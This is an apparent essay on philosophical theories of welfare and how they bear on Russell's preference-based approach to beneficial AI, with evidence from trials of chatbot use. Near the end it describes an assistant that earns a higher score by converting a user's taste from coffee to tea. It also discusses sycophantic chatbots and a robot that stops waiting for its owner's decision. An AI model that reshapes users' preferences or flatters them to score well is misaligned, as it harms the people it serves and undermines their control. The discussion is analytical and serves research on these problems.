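Suppose the robot has completed step B and knows exactly what the woman it serves prefers. According to step C, satisfying those preferences makes her life go well. The robot can't find out whether this is true by watching her longer, because it depends on what it is for a life to go well for the person living it. Philosophers call this welfare or well-being.

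Welfare differs from moral goodness, since an admirable life can go badly for the person who leads it. It also differs from its usual causes. Heathwood (2020) notes in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that clean water makes people better off, but only by leading to other things that are good for people in themselves. A theory of welfare is an account of what those things are.

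### What Russell means by a preference

In Russell's thought experiment about two films, a person chooses which of two whole lives she would rather lead. Few of the choices that a robot could observe are of this kind. Russell imagines a careers adviser who offers a school-leaver a choice between becoming a librarian and becoming a coal miner. She may hesitate because she doesn't know how well she would tolerate coal dust, because she can't work out how to make the best of either career, or because the local mine might close. Her answer is indirect evidence of which life she would prefer, and Russell warns against treating it as the preference itself.

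People can also be wrong about their own preferences. Some people love durian, and others compare the fruit to sewage. Russell deliberately avoided trying it before his book came out, so he didn't know whether he would like it, but he thinks there was already a fact about it. Someone might avoid durian all her life, convinced that she would hate it, while a robot that knew her genes could predict that she would love it.

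A preference in Russell's sense is therefore how a person would rank futures if she saw them in full, which may differ from what she chooses, says or even believes she wants. He still links preferences to behaviour, because he doubts that it means anything to say she has a preference that would make no difference to any choice, even a hypothetical one.

Russell leaves the content of preferences entirely to the people who have them, because he doubts that designers can specify values correctly. He also doesn't think machines need a moral theory to resolve dilemmas. A dilemma has good arguments on both sides, so the survival of the human race isn't one, and a machine could get most dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe.

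The editor Nathan Gardels objected that humanity has never agreed on one conception of the good life. According to Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replied that he knew of nobody in the field who was trying to install one. A machine that served everyone's preferences would follow communitarian values when its actions affected only communitarians and individualist values when they affected only individualists.

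This position still relies on a theory of welfare that many philosophers reject. Russell endorses the economist John Harsanyi's principle that the ultimate test of what is good for someone "can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

### Pleasure, desire and the list

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into the three families that Derek Parfit set out in "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine designed to promote welfare would have a different objective under each.

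| Family | What makes a life go well | What a machine would maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Happiness | The balance of pleasure over pain in her experience |
| Desire theories | Getting what one wants | How closely the world matches her desires, whether or not she finds out |
| Objective lists | Certain goods, such as knowledge, love and developing one's abilities, whether or not one wants them | How many of the listed goods she has, and how much of each |

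Somebody would have to define pleasure before programming a robot to follow hedonism, even though hedonism looks like the simplest of these accounts to program. Parfit points out that quenching a thirst, listening to music and reading a tragedy have no particular feeling in common. He suggests they are alike in that people want each experience while they are having it. This leads to what he calls preference-hedonism, on which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. A preference-hedonist robot would have respected his refusal, whereas a robot that maximised pleasant feelings would have given him the drugs.

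The best-known objection to hedonism is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Scientists put a person in a tank and stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She can choose the experiences in advance, and once inside she won't know that they are unreal. If only experience mattered, she ought to enter the tank for life whenever it offered better experiences than the world. Nozick thought we would refuse, because we want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do.

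A hedonist can answer that people refuse to enter the tank because they are attached to the lives they have. Someone who learned that she had been in the tank all along might well choose to stay. This answer doesn't address an example from Parfit, in which a person strongly wants not to be deceived, but others deceive him and he never finds out. For a hedonist, nothing bad has happened to him, because the deception made no difference to his experience.

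Russell mentions a modern version of this worry from Stuart Armstrong, in which superintelligent machines that maximise pleasure "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". A robot that serves preferences will avoid this as long as people prefer real lives. But Russell describes each of his two films as a virtual experience of the life it shows. If the films showed only what the viewer would see and feel, the film of a life in the tank would be identical to the film of the real life it imitated, and she would have no basis for preferring either. The films therefore have to include facts she would never discover while living those lives, such as that her friends don't exist.

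Desire theories give a plausible answer about the tank, but they have trouble with John Rawls's example of someone whose one wish is to spend his life counting the blades of grass in various lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics instead, and he still prefers to count. A desire theory implies that counting is better for him, and a robot that served his preferences would help him do it. The theory also implies that if someone most wants to hurt people undetected, his best life is one in which he succeeds. Some desire theorists reply that no well-informed person really has such preferences. Parfit finds this inadequate, because anyone who accepts that such a life would be bad for the man who wanted it has already given up the theory.

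An objective list can include mathematical achievement and leave out counting grass. Suppose a robot with such a list steers the man into a mathematics department. He proves useful theorems, wins prizes, feels nothing, and would still rather be outside counting. It is hard to see what he has gained. Heathwood quotes Peter Railton for the underlying principle that whatever is good for a person must connect with something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. A list theorist can add enjoyment to the list, but the theory will still imply that the prizes benefit a man who doesn't care about them.

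Parfit ends by suggesting that each side may have seen half of the truth. Perhaps what is good for people is to engage in worthwhile activities that they strongly want to engage in, and either the activity or the desire alone has little or no value. On that view, neither life does the grass counter much good. That may be right, but it gives his robot little guidance on how to help him.

Some AI researchers want machines to aim at something closer to a list. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They cite research that measures flourishing by health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and they note that the preferences used to train language models don't necessarily match it. Because they also worry about paternalism, they would let users decide how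 a system treats them. One person could authorise a system to hold her to her long-term goals, and another could choose one that simply follows instructions. People's preferences would then determine whether a list applies to them, so the grass counter could decline to have one applied to him.

Heathwood points out that the theories agree about most actual people, because most people want and enjoy most of what appears on the usual lists of goods. A robot choosing between coffee and tea therefore doesn't need to settle the dispute. The agreement is less reassuring when a powerful machine searches for the best possible outcome, because the option that scores highest on one theory may be something like the tank, which no ordinary life resembles.

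### From a satisfied preference to a better life

Written out in full, the argument for step C needs more premises than its one-line version suggests:

1. The machine brings about the future that the person prefers.
2. She prefers it because of how her own life goes in it.
3. She isn't mistaken about what that future contains.
4. If a person wants her own life to go a certain way, and isn't mistaken about it, then its going that way is good for her, and the more she wants it, the better it is.
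5. So the machine brings about the future that is best for her.

#### False beliefs

In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Russell's definition works well here. The man doesn't prefer the future in which he drinks petrol, so when he reaches for the glass, a robot that knows what is in it should conclude that he would like some gin. Heathwood defends a theory that counts people's actual desires, without correcting them for ignorance. Such a theory can also imply that the man is better off not drinking the petrol, because drinking it would fulfil one desire and frustrate many others.

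Even a fully informed person's preferences may depend on which life she ends up living. Parfit compares going to a party with staying at home to read *King Lear*, and supposes that he would be glad of whichever he chose. If only his actual preferences counted, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He concludes that we should compare how strongly he would favour each evening if he chose it. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, the play gives him the better evening. Russell, by contrast, says that the answer to his film question depends on who the viewer is now. The two approaches can disagree about any life that would change the person who leads it.

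#### The stranger on the train

Parfit also imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit ever hearing of it. Parfit's desire has been fulfilled, but it is implausible that his own life has gone any better.

Russell's own model of altruism makes room for cases like this. He divides a person's preferences into those about her intrinsic well-being, which covers things like shelter, warmth and safety, and those about the well-being of others. He grants that people dispute whether the two separate neatly. For Alice, who cares about Bob, the model is

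U(Alice) = w(Alice) + C × w(Bob)

where w stands for intrinsic well-being and C for how much she cares about him. Suppose that C is 0.5, her well-being is 10 and his is 4, which gives her a utility of 12. Her robot then spends much of her savings on Bob's medical treatment. Her well-being falls to 8, his rises to 12, and her utility is now 8 + 0.5 × 12 = 14. If the theorems about assistance games take this utility as the reward, the robot has made Alice better off. By Russell's measure of her own well-being, it has made her worse off.

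Alice may be delighted with the robot, but she has still given something up. If whatever a person most wants is best for her, nobody can knowingly sacrifice her own good for someone else's, because most wanting to do so would make it best for her. Mark Overvold raised this problem of self-sacrifice as an objection to desire theories in 1980.

The usual reply is to count only desires about one's own life, which Parfit calls the Success Theory. He tests it by imagining that he is an exile who will never hear from his children again. According to the theory, it is not bad for him if an avalanche kills one of them. But if one can't find work and another becomes a thief because of how he brought them up, that is bad for him even if he never knows, since he wanted to be a successful parent and has failed. Parfit argues that it would be just as bad for him if they failed only after his death. Overvold's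 restriction rules out such harm by counting only desires for things that can be true at a given time only if the person exists then.

Heathwood thinks both restrictions exclude too much. A football fan may want her team to win as strongly as she wants anything in her own life, and it seems good for her when it does. Philosophers have discussed the problem since the 1980s without agreeing on a solution.

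An assistant built with this restriction would also work against some of Alice's wishes. If she asked it to pay for a stranger's treatment, it would count the cost to her and no benefit, so it would try to stop the payment. A robot that works for Alice should take her concern for the stranger into account, even if a theory of welfare should ignore it.

#### The willing addict

A desire can be about one's own life and involve no mistake, yet still seem not worth fulfilling. Parfit imagines injecting someone with a drug that makes her wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, the craving hurts only if she goes without for an hour, and he gives her all she needs. Suppose each dose fulfils a desire of strength 10, and her frustrated wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2 each day. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires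 minus frustrated ones, she gains 8 a day from the drug, or 2,920 a year. Parfit doesn't believe that she is better off at all.

The theory can't just ignore desires that people would rather not have. Someone in agony would rather not have the desire for it to stop, but that desire should count, because agony is obviously bad for her. Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is not to be an addict.

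Heathwood doubts that Parfit's case of the harmless drug is possible. Parfit himself holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so a dose that someone badly wants can't leave her feeling nothing. And a craving that causes no distress or harm isn't an addiction in the textbook sense. It looks more like wanting coffee every morning and always getting it. This is a good reply to Parfit's case, but it helps less with real addicts, who may go on craving a drug they no longer enjoy.

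Choosing between Russell's films expresses a global preference, because each film shows a whole life. The assistance game instead adds up rewards from separate moments. Russell admits that researchers originally adopted such sums for mathematical convenience. In his example, someone prefers five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five worth 10 each. The second series has the larger total, but her preference violates no law of mathematics.

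Parfit's other argument against adding shows how much this can matter. He compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is always barely worth living, and thinks the fifty years are better. If a superb year is worth 10 and a drab one 1, the fifty years total 500, and the drab life passes that total in its 501st year.

In an assistance game, the comparison also depends on γ, the discount factor for later rewards. If γ is 0.99 per year, the superb years are worth about 395 and the endless drab years 100, so the robot chooses the superb life. If γ is 0.999, the values are about 488 and 1,000, so it chooses the drab life. Learning more about her preferences won't change γ, because γ is part of the game's definition.

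Heathwood accepts that the drab life is better. Living twice as long, with each year 95 per cent as good, seems a clear improvement. After 45 such exchanges, each year is only about a tenth as good as at first, but anyone who accepts every exchange seems bound to accept the long, drab life that results.

### What she would want if she knew more

If people's preferences go wrong because they lack information, one remedy is to ask what they would prefer if they had more. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick suggested that a person's good might be what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything he could do. Parfit notes that Sidgwick went on to reject this idea, though people who quote him seldom notice. Sidgwick thought that a person could know all the facts and still desire something irrational. The grass counter is an example, since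 he is already well informed.

In Railton's 1986 version, the informed self is an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, and the answer is clear fluids. What the informed Lonnie would want for himself doesn't matter, because someone who knew everything would have different needs from someone who is lost and thirsty.

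In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligent machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were". It would act where their wishes agreed, and hold back where they conflicted or where it couldn't predict them. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid writing a list of values, to stop a few programmers from imposing theirs, and to leave room for moral progress, so that the machine would not preserve its builders' mistakes for ever. The designers would still have to make choices that could change the result. Nick Bostrom has asked, for example, whether the machine should extrapolate the wishes of people with severe dementia.

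Russell idealises people much less. The viewer in his example learns more about two possible lives but otherwise stays as she is. Russell wants machines to serve the current preferences of current people.

The further a machine extrapolates from a person's actual preferences, the less the extrapolated self may resemble anyone alive. Suppose that a woman loves her garden, her football team and her brother. Her extrapolated self has read everything, has thought for the equivalent of a thousand years, and no longer cares about any of them. A machine that followed this self's preferences might dig up the garden even though she still loves it. In the 1990s, Connie Rosati objected to informed-desire theories because a fully informed self might be too different from the actual person for its judgments to have special authority over her. David Sobel argued that such a being might look back on its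 former life much as we would look on severe brain damage. Railton's adviser is therefore a good guide only if he still cares about the person he is advising as she is now.

Yudkowsky's formula partly addresses this, because it also lets people's wishes guide how the machine extrapolates those wishes. The woman could ask the machine to keep her attached to her brother. But that request comes from her present self, and could contain the kind of mistake the extrapolation was supposed to remove. Correcting her only a little will leave many mistakes in place, while correcting her a great deal may produce a future that appeals to her as little as the prizes did to the grass counter.

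### Evidence and respect

A machine might have good reason to attend to preferences even if welfare doesn't consist in satisfying them.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that satisfying a preference doesn't in itself make anyone better off, but that preferences are often good evidence of what does. They are reliable evidence when people are choosing for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and judge well. Someone's choice of coffee easily meets these conditions, but their choice of pension may not. Alice's decision to pay for Bob's treatment is almost no evidence about her own welfare, because she wasn't trying to benefit herself.

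Hausman's view explains why a robot that follows people's preferences would usually do them good, and it avoids the objections about strangers and grass. But it would be risky to build this view into the assistance game by replacing the human's preferences with her welfare. The off-switch theorem assumes that the human knows what the robot's action is worth, and she is far more likely to know whether she prefers the action than whether it is good for her. The desk-clearing robot stops waiting for her decision if she makes mistakes too often. If every misjudgment about her welfare counts as a mistake, this is more likely to happen, and the robot will then clear her desk for her own good without asking. So there is a case for having machines pursue preferences even if preferences are only evidence of welfare, because people are better placed to correct a machine about what they want than about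 what is good for them.

People may also have a right to decide about their own lives, whatever the effect on their welfare. Alice is entitled to give her savings away even if she will be worse off. Russell comes close to this idea when he imagines Harriet, who wants to climb Everest. A robot could put her on the summit, but she would object because she wants the challenge. He says the robot should make sure she has the proper equipment and training, but it might also have to accept her right to run an appreciable risk of death. Such a right doesn't depend on the climb being good for her.

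Respecting a claim is also different from maximising a quantity. If Harriet tells the robot to stop choosing her meals, it should stop, even if it has correctly predicted that she would love durian. If preferences matter only because people are entitled to have others respect them, then a proof that a machine satisfies them would show that it treats its owner properly, but she could still be worse off with it.

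Russell tends to deal with worries about autonomy by treating autonomy as one more thing people prefer. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he says that in the long run people don't want to become enfeebled, so a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do with a child. This is a prediction about what people want, and in Science Focus he acknowledges that "short-sighted humans may disagree".

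In the same interview, Russell describes E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and hardly anybody does anything purposeful. He calls such a future a disaster, but most of Forster's characters seem content with it. If they would still choose that life after watching both films, their preferences give Russell no reason to call it a disaster for them, and he would need something like an objective list to justify that judgment.

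## How economists and psychologists measure welfare

Theories of welfare describe what makes a person better off, but nobody can directly observe how closely a person's life matches her desires. Economists and psychologists instead measure what people prefer, how they feel, and how they think their lives are going. If step C is right, measures of preference should broadly agree with the other two.

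### Money, ratings and moments

Economists usually measure a benefit by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to have it. The exact version is called the compensating variation (CV). For a woman who gets a robot, it is the sum of money that someone could then take from her to leave her exactly as well off, by her own preferences, as she was before:

U(robot, income − CV) = U(no robot, income)

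If she is indifferent between having the robot with £500 less and not having it, the CV is £500. If the robot makes her worse off, the CV is negative, and its size is the compensation she would need. For something she already has, economists often measure instead the least money she would accept to go without it. These measures fit desire theories best, because they count anything she would pay for, including the recovery of a stranger she will never hear of again.

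Psychologists more often ask people directly. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Each person judges her life by whatever standards she likes, so the answer comes closest to Parfit's global preferences. But she can judge only what she knows about her life. Parfit's deceived man might give his life a 9, although a desire theory implies that it is going badly.

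Another method is to prompt people several times a day to rate how they feel, or to have them turn a dial during an experience. Adding up the ratings, each weighted by how long the feeling lasts, gives what Daniel Kahneman called experienced utility, which is the natural measure of welfare for a hedonist.

Some economists combine life satisfaction with length of life. One wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, so someone who lives for 80 years at an average of 7 has 560 WELLBYs. In its 2021 guidance, the UK Treasury valued a WELLBY at about £13,000. The measure relies on the same theory as life satisfaction, but it also assumes that years simply add up, which Parfit rejects.

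### Half a minute more in cold water

Experienced utility can differ from people's memories of the same event. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, each student held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 seconds as the water warmed by about a degree but remained painful. Some students did the long trial first and others the short one. The students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14.

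After a minute, average discomfort was about 8.4 in both trials. In the long trial it then fell by 2.65 points, so discomfort averaged roughly 7 over the extra half minute, which added about 30 × 7 = 210 point-seconds of pain. A student who wanted as little pain as possible would not choose the long trial. But when the experimenters asked which trial to repeat, 22 of 32 students chose the long one. In a second run without the dial, 24 of 37 did.

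The students' memories explain the choice. In this and earlier experiments, people remembered an unpleasant episode roughly as the average of its worst and last moments, and its length made little difference. If the reading at 60 seconds was the worst, the short trial scores (8.4 + 8.4)/2 = 8.4 on this rule and the long one scores (8.3 + 5.7)/2 = 7. Most students said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although 17 of them knew it had lasted longer.

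Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. No student mentioned any advantage of the longer trial, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have refused a dry towel if offered one after 60 seconds. Russell raises the general problem in his Science Focus essay, asking whether a machine should serve the experiencing self or the remembering self.

The standard assistance game handles this case badly. Its reward function adds up the rewards of separate moments, and the two trials are the same for the first minute. A robot that takes the students' choice at face value must therefore infer that the last half minute had a positive reward, meaning that they would rather keep a hand in water at 15 °C than dry it with a towel. Acting on that inference would please neither the experiencing self nor the remembering self.

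### What people choose and what they think would make them happy

The students misremembered, so perhaps people who predicted their feelings correctly would choose whatever made them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people try to choose this way. They gave 2,699 respondents hypothetical decisions and compared the option people would choose with the one they expected to be better for their happiness or life satisfaction. In one decision, a job paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another paid $140,000 and allowed 6.

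The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time, and expected happiness predicted choices better than anything else the researchers measured. But the disagreements mostly went in one direction. In a nationally representative sample, 7 per cent thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but chose the money, while only 1 per cent did the reverse. Among students at Cornell University, the figures were 23 and 1 per cent. In all seven decisions that set money against something else, people's choices favoured money more than their predictions of happiness did.

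Students' choices matched their expectations of happiness most often when the choice was small. Among those who expected either an apple or an orange to make them happier, only 5 per cent chose the other fruit. When the choice was between following an interest and taking a more practical career path, 35 per cent chose the career although they expected the interest to make them happier, and 3 per cent chose the interest although they expected the career to. So if happiness is what matters, a robot that goes by people's choices can be trusted to pick fruit for them but is less reliable for career advice.

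People might be choosing badly, or they might want other things more than happiness. Purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped to explain choices that expected happiness did not. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes Benjamin's research as an attempt to learn whether scientists have misread such choices as mistakes. The 2012 surveys can't settle this, because they compared hypothetical choices with predicted happiness, and either could differ from what happens in real life. They do show that the gap is not entirely due to faulty predictions, since people passed over the option they expected to make them happier.

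### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied real choices and their consequences. They asked about 2,700 American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a random subset of those who asked for less than $102 to deactivate, and compared them with the rest of that group.

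Leaving freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with family and friends and partly watching television alone. It raised an index of well-being, which included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, by about 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread). This effect is small, but it is positive, whereas the money suggests a negative one. People's answers to text messages asking how they felt at that moment showed a smaller improvement, which could have been due to chance.

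So people demanded payment to give up Facebook, even though they felt slightly better without it. Afterwards, those who had left used Facebook less and put a lower price on it, which suggests that their original price was partly a mistake. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual methods may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. Leaving also made people less politically polarised and less well informed about the news. Anyone who sees knowledge as part of welfare would have to count being less informed against leaving.

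An AI system could make the measures disagree in the same way. Suppose a woman would pay up to £40 a month for an AI assistant that costs £15. Measured by willingness to pay, she gains £25 a month, or £300 a year. Suppose also that using it lowers her life satisfaction from 7.0 to 6.9 for that year, perhaps because she sees less of her colleagues. She then loses 0.1 WELLBYs, worth £1,300 at the Treasury's valuation.

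| Measure | Without the assistant | With it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay, less the price | £0 | £300 | Beneficial |
| Life satisfaction over the year | 7.0 | 6.9 | Harmful |

A different price for a WELLBY would change the size of the loss, but she would still be better off by one measure and worse off by the other. An assistant could therefore be correctly proven beneficial by the first measure and still be harmful by the second.

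The loss would also be hard to detect. At £13,000 a point, a fall of 0.023 points would cancel her £300. People's answers to the life satisfaction question typically have a standard deviation of about 2, so a simple trial would need nearly 120,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall that small.

### Keeping choice as the standard

Many economists prefer to measure welfare by people's choices rather than their survey answers, because using surveys seems to put the researcher's idea of a good life above the person's own. But standard economics assumes that people choose consistently, and psychologists have shown that choices often change with the wording of a question, the default option or the time of day.

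In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), a founding paper of behavioural welfare economics, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to keep choice as the standard of welfare. They describe each choice by the options available and the circumstances of choosing, such as which option came first. They count one option as better for a person than another if, whatever the circumstances, she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice between them changes with the circumstances, their method does not rank the two.

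If the woman usually drinks tea when the tea is at the front of the cupboard, but coffee when the coffee is, neither drink is better for her by this test. The test can also give a range where standard economics would give one number. If someone would want $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks before she has tried a break from it, and $80 afterwards, four weeks of Facebook is worth between $80 and $100 to her.

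If choices made in enough odd circumstances were counted, the method would hardly ever show which option is better. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to exclude some choices, for example when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. The choice of the man who mistook petrol for gin is easy to exclude. The cold-water students' choices are fairly easy to exclude too, since most of them were wrong about which trial had hurt more.

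The objection is that someone has to judge which choices to set aside, and can't base that judgement on the choices alone. The survey couldn't show that the Cornell students who preferred the practical career had made a factual error. An economist who ignored their choice because the other path would make them happier would be judging their welfare by happiness rather than by choice. Brain scans or reaction times might show that people decide differently when they are tired or tempted, but concluding that the tired decision should be ignored requires a further premise. Armstrong and Mindermann's robot needed the same kind of premise to tell a preference from a bias.

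This seriously limits the method, but economists can still use it to judge what is better for a person wherever that person's choices agree. They must also state which choices they have excluded. A robot built on this method would bring coffee to someone who always chose coffee, but would ask the woman with the cupboard what she wanted. The £40 assistant would also be acceptable under this method, unless somebody could show what she had misunderstood when she subscribed.

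### What chatbots do to the people who use them

Researchers have begun to run trials that measure how AI systems affect users. The best-known early one, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

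For a given amount of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on it more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but participants decided how long to talk, so these differences could partly be because people having a bad month talked more.

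Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse off than they would have been without it, which is Russell's baseline. The trial wasn't designed to do so. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the trial's preregistered questions, which compare one kind of chatbot or conversation with another. The four main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. All four matter to welfare, but none measures how well a person's life is going overall.

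*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did compare users with people who didn't have the product. The researchers gave some of 486 American students an app called Flourish, in which a chatbot suggests activities such as writing a journal or paying someone a compliment, and put the others on a waiting list. After six weeks, the app users reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness had fallen more. The groups did not differ in negative feelings, depression or anxiety. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and another owns shares in it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the benefit could have come from taking part in a programme that users expected to help. Even so, this is the most favourable result so far against the right baseline, and the app is designed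 to encourage users to connect with other people.

General-purpose chatbots have done less well. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. It found that 75 per cent of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they followed its advice, but that this did not improve their well-being.

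#### Liked at first

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people benefit when a chatbot acts like a friend. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder and had 2,028 British adults talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the month, people became sadder about conversations ending, most of all with the warm versions, and 23 per cent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less.

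The warm versions briefly lifted people's mood but made no measurable difference to their emotional health after a month. People who talked about emotional matters ended up slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who talked about politics. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on preferences expressed after a single interaction, when a warm manner is most appealing. A machine that learned perfectly from those preferences would overestimate how much people will like that manner later.

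A finding of no difference does not rule out an assistant like the one in the example. The data are consistent with warmth changing emotional health by anywhere from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. If life satisfaction also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, the loss would be 0.1 points, the same loss that outweighed the woman's £300.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of a gap between what people choose and what is good for them. It compared a chatbot that affirmed whatever users thought with one that stayed neutral. After three weeks, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others. They seem to have been less satisfied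 because they compared the people they knew with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood. In a separate study, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6 per cent wanted to keep talking to the flattering one, which they said understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

These were different people, so the studies don't show that those who chose flattery were the ones it harmed. Three weeks is also a short time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers about a year. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and found that using them for companionship predicted lower well-being later, through less contact with people. Only 439 of them answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. The study also didn't assign people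 to have a companion, so something else in their lives may have led them both to the characters and to lower well-being.

### Scores for answers

Trials take weeks and cost a lot, so developers also want tests they can run on a new model in an afternoon. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard et al., 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests a model with 1,229 questions and uses other language models to grade many of the answers. The questions cover seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The best of the first 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100.

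The benchmark combines the seven scores using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A model that scores 90 in six areas and 30 in the seventh gets 77, whereas an ordinary average would give 81. This method reflects the view that strength in one part of life doesn't fully make up for weakness in another. The choice of areas also depends on a view of welfare, since a hedonist would object to giving faith its own score, and many users might too.

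Such a score measures what a model writes, so it can rise without anyone's life improving. Most of Luettgau's participants thought the advice they received was worth following, but it did not improve their well-being. A benchmark can be a useful early warning if models that score well also help people in trials, but we only know whether they do by running those trials.

*Positive Alignment*, a May 2026 proposal by Laukkonen and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, criticizes most existing benchmarks for testing only for failures, such as falsehoods or harmful instructions. It compares this with twentieth-century psychology, which became good at diagnosing illness but offered little guidance on living well. A model that passes every safety test may be merely "not-unsafe". The proposal calls for training data and evaluations specifically for flourishing.

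But they decline to define flourishing. What makes a life good may vary with culture, circumstances and stage of life, so they want systems that can represent many goods and the trade-offs between them. They warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. This is reasonable given how much these measures disagree, and it guards against a company imposing its preferred theory on a billion users.

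It also makes a proof of benefit harder, because the theorems about assistance games need a single quantity. One could instead try to prove that a machine makes a person better off on every measure, much as Benavoli and colleagues' robot prefers an option only if it scores higher on all of a person's utilities. A hedonist and an economist could both accept that theorem, but it would cover far fewer machines. It would not cover the £40 assistant, and whether the woman should keep it would depend on how she weighed the £300 against the tenth of a point.

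## Preferences that change, and machines that change them

The way she weighs the money against the tenth of a point may change while she uses the assistant. The assistance game excludes this possibility because her preferences, θ, are fixed throughout. Real preferences change with age, habit, hunger and company, and a machine that talks to someone every day may change them too.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a woman who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which of two sincere requests to follow. The decision is harder if the assistant caused her to change her mind. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries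 about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content, though the change might have horrified her at the start.

### When changing a taste pays better than serving it

The coffee drinker in the drinks example values coffee at 1, tea at 0.6 and no drink at 0. Suppose again that her coffee machine works seven times in ten, the kettle never fails, and there is no time to make a second drink. A robot that tries to make coffee every morning gives her an expected value of 0.7 a day, or 70 over a hundred days.

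Suppose also that ten mornings of tea would turn her into a tea drinker, who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0.2. A robot that serves only tea scores 10 × 0.6 = 6 while her taste is changing and 90 × 1 = 90 afterwards, for a total of 96. The robot is right about her preferences throughout. It scores higher over any period of 14 days or more because tea drinkers are easier to please.

The total of 96 scores each morning by the preferences she has that morning. Other ways of counting give other verdicts:

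| Preferences that count | Trying for coffee | Converting her to tea |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has each morning | 70 | 96 |
| Her earlier ones throughout | 70 | 60 |
| Her later ones throughout | 14 | 100 |

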